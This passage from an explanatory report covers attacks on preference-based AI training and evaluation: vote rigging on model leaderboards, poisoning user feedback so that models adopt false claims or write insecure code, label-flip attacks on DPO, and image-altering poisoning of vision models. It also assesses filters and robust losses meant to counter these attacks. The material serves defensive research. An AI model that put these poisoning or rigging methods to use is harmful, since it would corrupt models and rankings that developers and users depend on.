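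Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied 55 models and more than 100,000 LMArena votes. Many models could gain two or three places with false votes amounting to less than 2 percent of the total, and the largest gain from false votes was 20 places. The researchers also tested two kinds of manipulation that need no false votes:

- Adding copies of another model. A model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals lowers the rivals' scores. Ten copies moved one model from 19th to 4th place.
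- Choosing favourable prompts. Users can write all their prompts in a language that the target handles unusually well, and vote honestly.

All three methods together raised a model by up to 45 places. The second kind of manipulation changes the ranking by changing the mix of prompts. Checking for agreement wouldn't reveal it, because other honest users would vote the same way on the same prompts.

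Small numbers of votes matter partly because the ranking is fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) finds that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change the top of a ranking. It reports similar fragility on sites that compare models for vision, web design and search.

The published attacks are simulations. In early 2025 Chatbot Arena said that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking, though such an attempt might be hard to notice. If one model normally beats another 52 percent of the time, ten votes in a row for the first model from one account would occur by chance about once in 700 times, so such a streak would be suspicious. The same ten votes would not stand out if they came from ten different accounts.

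Most of the site's defences therefore make it harder to get accounts and cast votes. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast users can vote and malicious-user detection, and was adding logins and a CAPTCHA. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tested several defences and concluded that sites need stronger ones.

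## Can filtering protect a model trained on preferences?

Feedback on a language model often comes from one person per item. A user sees two answers to a question that nobody else has asked and picks one. The resulting preference pair has a single label, so there are no other labels to compare it with.

Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Chatbot Arena, but scores individual responses instead of whole models. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour.

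Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the original. For each pair, let

*z* = β × [log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected responses, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the reference model's probabilities, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. DPO minimises −log σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the probability that the model implicitly gives to the label. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, *z* is log 4 and σ(*z*) is 80 percent.

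If the label on a preference pair is false, a filter can detect this only by comparing the pair with pairs on other prompts. The comparison requires some model of what people prefer, and often the only data for building one are the same suspect pairs.

### One hostile user among many

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests three reasons why user feedback seems a low-risk source of training data. Many honest users should dilute the influence of one hostile user. Preference training supposedly changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. And users can only rate what the model writes, not insert their own text.

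The attacker in these experiments has an ordinary account and controls only the prompts and the ratings. They prompt the model so that it sometimes makes a false claim, then rate those responses highly so that it keeps making the claim after the developer retrains it on user feedback. Most of the reported results use Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method related to DPO that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses.

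Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the training data to find an upper bound on the attack's effect. The attacker poisoned 10 percent of the 2,000 examples. The trained model chose the false claim in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93 percent of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general ability hardly changed, from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. Preference training can therefore change what a model states as fact without an ordinary benchmark revealing it.

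With only prompts and ratings, the attacker did less well. The rate at which the model chose a false claim about a fictional animal rose from 5 percent to 51 or 65 percent, depending on the type of prompt. Guessing between the two options would have produced a rate of 50 percent, so the 51 percent may mean only that the model had become unsure. The rate for false financial news rose from 34 percent to 81 percent.

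The false facts mostly failed to appear when the model was asked open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. It went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was much easier to promote. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60 percent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it contradict what it knows.

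The attack was also far weaker under DPO. The paper reports 11 percent for multiple choice (it is unclear whether this is the final rate or the increase) and 5 percent for open questions. It calls these results comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's figures of 51 and 65 percent.

The false financial news experiment provides evidence against dilution. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They argue that honest feedback on other subjects does little to contradict the false claim. Honest users dilute a hostile user's feedback when they rate the same thing, but most of them never ask about it.

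It is unclear how far this applies to commercial systems, because the tests used small open models and simulated feedback, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. A developer who keeps records by account should easily spot a hundred ratings from one account that favor the same unusual claim. Limiting the number of ratings per account would also help, though an attacker could open more accounts.

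### How much poison does it take?

Those 100 examples were just under 1 percent of the data. Theoretical results appear to imply that an attacker needs far more. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds pairs to an existing dataset to make the trained model behave like a chosen target model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

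The theorems are weaker than that summary. They give an upper bound, proportional to the size of the dataset, on how many added pairs an attack needs. This bound can be very loose. If β and the relevant distances all equal 1, the bound for 10,000 clean pairs is about 144,000 added pairs, but this doesn't show that a much smaller number would fail.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Leaving out the permitted error and some rounding, the attacker needs at least

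3.6 × λ × *D*² − *n*

pairs, where *n* is the number of clean pairs, *D* is the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference. If λ is 1 and *D* is 10, an attacker who starts with an empty dataset needs about 360 pairs. But the bound falls as *n* rises, and with more than 360 clean pairs it says nothing at all. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this. So the theory leaves open whether poisoning a large dataset always takes a large injection.

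The two lines of work differ mainly in the attacker's goal. In the theory, the attacker wants a model that matches the target across the whole range of prompts, including those where honest data conflict with the target. In Hillel and colleagues' work, the attacker wants the model to adopt one claim, about which honest users have said little or nothing.

A small calculation shows that even the theory's own version of DPO allows both answers. Suppose 100 poisoned pairs promote a claim that depends on a single weight *w*, which no honest pair affects. With β and λ both equal to 1 and the two responses differing by one unit in the relevant feature, training stops where the pull of the poison equals the pull of the penalty:

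100/(1 + e^*w*) = *w*

The solution is about 3.4, which gives the false label a probability of about 97 percent. The number of honest pairs doesn't appear in the equation, so the result is the same with 10,000 or 10 million of them. But if 100 honest pairs contradict the claim, the two groups cancel and *w* stays at zero. An attacker would then have to outnumber the honest pairs on that subject, and a larger dataset probably contains more of them.

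The answer also depends on how the developer sets the penalty. The equation sums the loss over all pairs. If the developer averages it instead and keeps λ at 1, the same 100 pairs among 10,000 move *w* by only about 0.005. A penalty this strong relative to the loss makes dilution work, but it also limits what the model can learn from honest feedback on rare subjects.

Yang and colleagues derive a different limit for an attacker who can only flip existing labels. At the target, the flips must cancel the total pull of the honest pairs away from it, and each flip contributes at most 2β. If 10,000 honest pairs exert an average net pull of 0.1 each and β is 1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. With 100,000 such pairs, the attacker needs at least 5,000, so the share of labels flipped matters here. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and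 Lai (2026) tested an attack aimed at the whole model on 6,000 pairs. Flipping 30 percent of the labels did about seven times as much damage as flipping 5 percent.

### Agreement among reward models

Brodley and Friedl's procedure can be applied to preference pairs with little change, using reward models in place of classifiers. The filter discards a pair if most of the reward models that weren't trained on it score the rejected response above the chosen one.

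This should catch many careless labels, but it should also discard more honest ones than before, because preferences are often hard to predict. If three reward models each contradict an honest label 30 percent of the time, independently, a majority vote discards 21.6 percent of the honest pairs. Those losses won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose 30 percent of users prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. The reward models will tend to learn the preference for long answers, and the filter will then discard many of the minority's honest choices.

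Coordinated poison should survive if the developer splits the data at random, because the reward models that evaluate each poisoned pair have trained on most of the other poisoned pairs. A planted rule survived the three classifiers for the same reason. These are predictions based on how the filter works, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly the reward models would learn the claim.

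Splitting the data by account would be better, because all of one user's pairs would then fall into the same part, and the reward models that judge them would not have been trained on that user's data. These models would probably reject a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but they would be less useful for checking a claim about yesterday's share prices. An attacker with accounts in several parts could still influence the models that judge each account's pairs.

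### Losses designed for random errors

A developer can change the loss so that false labels do less harm, instead of discarding pairs. Yang and colleagues compared several such methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit comments, with 30 percent of the labels flipped. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do.

One method, rDPO, corrects for a known rate ε of random flips. If ℓ(*z*) is the ordinary loss, and ℓ(−*z*) the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

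[(1 − ε) × ℓ(*z*) − ε × ℓ(−*z*)] / (1 − 2ε)

When each label flips independently with probability ε, the average of this expression equals the loss on the true label. At ε = 0.3 it simplifies to ℓ(*z*) − 0.75*z*. The extra term pushes the model further toward every label it sees, true or false. This restores the honest signal that random flips partly cancel, but when the flips are coordinated, it also strengthens the attacker's signal.

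DR-DPO is closer to a consensus filter. It weights each pair according to how well the current model fits the label. In the version tested, a label that the model gives a 90 percent probability counts nine times as much as one it gives 10 percent.

The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data. KL divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ, but it doesn't measure whether the responses are good. In the targeted attack, the flipped labels were chosen to push the model in the opposite direction from clean training.

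| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The method that did best against random flips did worst against targeted ones, even though it was given the exact share of flipped labels. DR-DPO did nearly as badly. As the model learns from the flipped labels, correctly labeled pairs that contradict them become harder to fit and receive less weight.

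WDPO and KLDPO address a different problem, where the people who supply the preferences differ from those who will use the model. They were the most stable here, but models trained with them were almost as far from the clean model without an attack as with one.

### Honest labels and altered images

All of these methods are designed to find false labels or limit their influence. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attack models that answer questions about images, using poisoned pairs in which every label is correct. In one pair, the image shows Joe Biden, the question is who this is, and the preferred answer is "Biden" rather than "Trump". The attack alters only the image, with changes too small for people to notice easily. After training, the model identifies pictures of Trump as Biden.

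These are the attack's success rates on a model with 2 billion parameters, next to two comparisons:

| Intended mistake | Poisoned share | Altered images, honest labels | Unaltered images, false labels | Random alterations, honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump identified as Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 2.5% |
| Red cars called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| Red traffic lights called green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 1.0% |

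The attack worked about as well with correct labels as with false ones, so a filter that removed every false label would give no protection against it. The model also kept answering correctly about the kinds of pictures in the poisoned pairs, such as real photographs of Biden, and its general abilities hardly changed.

The attacker needs a way to contribute images and the model's weights from before training, which are public for open models. A defender could look for the altered images in the model's learned features instead of checking labels, but this may not work well. The attack builds on the technique behind *Witches' Brew*, and the outlier filter in that study found altered photographs only slightly more often than chance.

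### Trim-K Robust-DPO

Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K Robust-DPO, a filter that doesn't try to tell false labels from true ones but removes the preference pairs whose labels would do the most damage if someone had flipped them.

The theory covers log-linear models, which represent each response by a fixed list of features, in this case 384 numbers that a small language model computes from the text. A log-linear model scores a response by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The probability of the response is proportional to e raised to that score. Training changes only the weights.

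For each pair, let *v* be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. An honest label pulls the weights along *v* with a strength of β(1 − σ(*z*)), so the pull weakens as the model becomes more confident. If someone flips the label, the pair pulls the opposite way with a strength of βσ(*z*). The difference between the two is

β(1 − σ(*z*)) + βσ(*z*) = β

times *v*, whatever the current weights are. Suppose β is 1 and *v* has length 0.5. If the model gives the true label a probability of 80 percent, the honest pull is 0.1 and the flipped pull is 0.4 in the other direction. At 50 percent, both are 0.25. The flip changes the gradient by 0.5 in either case.

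A developer can therefore calculate, before training starts, how much damage each flip could do. This impact score is β times the length of *v*, so it is high when the two responses have very different features. Flipping a label reverses *v* but doesn't change its length, so an attacker can't use flips to change the ranking by impact score. Ranking this way avoids masking, which defeats filters that learn what is normal from the poisoned data.

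The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the impact score of every pair.
2. Remove the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of labels that an attacker could have flipped.
3. Train on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and *K* is 50. The 50 highest scores are all 1.5, and the next highest is 0.5. Without trimming, 50 flips could change the average gradient by up to 50 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.075. After trimming, even if all 50 flips are among the remaining 950 pairs, they can change it by at most 50 × 0.5/950 = 0.026. This limit holds whichever pairs were flipped, so nobody has to identify them.

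Removing 50 pairs also changes the gradient when their labels are honest. Yang and colleagues bound this effect by adding *K* times the highest remaining score to the sum of the removed scores and dividing the total by the number of pairs. Here the bound is (25 + 75)/1,000 = 0.1, which raises the total guarantee to 0.126, compared with 0.075 without trimming. The guarantee is worse with trimming for any set of scores, because the allowance for lost honest data already includes all the change that flipping the removed pairs could have caused. Trimming helps only when the real effect of losing those pairs is much smaller than the allowance, as it will be if the model would learn roughly the same things from them as from the rest. With a real effect of 0.01, the total would be 0.036, about half the figure without trimming.

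The guarantee for the trained model is even looser. It divides the error in the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small gradient error can move the weights far from those values. A penalty for moving away from the reference model adds curvature, but it also limits how much the model can learn from honest data.

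### What trimming achieved and what it cost

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on the same Reddit comparisons and set *K* to 48,000, the true number of flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K is a variant that reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of removing them.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
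| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, which is its easiest case. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed 48,000 pairs, but these included only 42 percent of the flipped ones. The other 27,768 pairs it removed were influential and had not been flipped. The share of false labels fell only from 30 to 25 percent.

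Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130. Trimming did help, since removing the same number of pairs at random gave a slightly worse result. WDPO did better than any version of Trim-K in this test, with a distance of 0.103.

On clean data, Trim-K does no harm if the developer knows that there has been no attack and sets *K* to zero. With *K* at 48,000 and no attack, the filter discarded 30 percent of the honest pairs and ended 0.018 from the clean model, compared with 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.069 for the penalty. In smaller tests on three datasets, flipping 5 percent of the labels did less damage to undefended DPO than the penalty did.

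*K* is also hard to choose. The guarantee requires it to be at least the true number of flips, which a developer will rarely know. In one experiment with 20 percent of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose the *K* that kept the model closest to one trained on clean data, a comparison that a real developer couldn't make. For plain Trim-K, the best choice was not to trim at all in eight of nine runs. The versions with a penalty were less sensitive to *K* and beat undefended DPO at every value tried.

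The proofs don't extend to the neural networks that developers train, because the effect of flipping a label changes as the network's weights change. A preliminary test on a very small network, with fixed text features as input, showed the same pattern. Under a targeted attack on 30 percent of the labels, Trim-K alone did worse than DPO (0.297 compared with 0.213), but Trim-K with the penalty did better than the penalty alone (0.115 compared with 0.141). Recalculating the impact scores during training helped a little.

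The guarantee also covers only flipped labels on existing pairs. A hostile user who rates new conversations adds pairs to the data, and Jian and Yang's altered images change the features. In both cases the attacker can affect *v*, and therefore the ranking that determines which pairs the filter removes.
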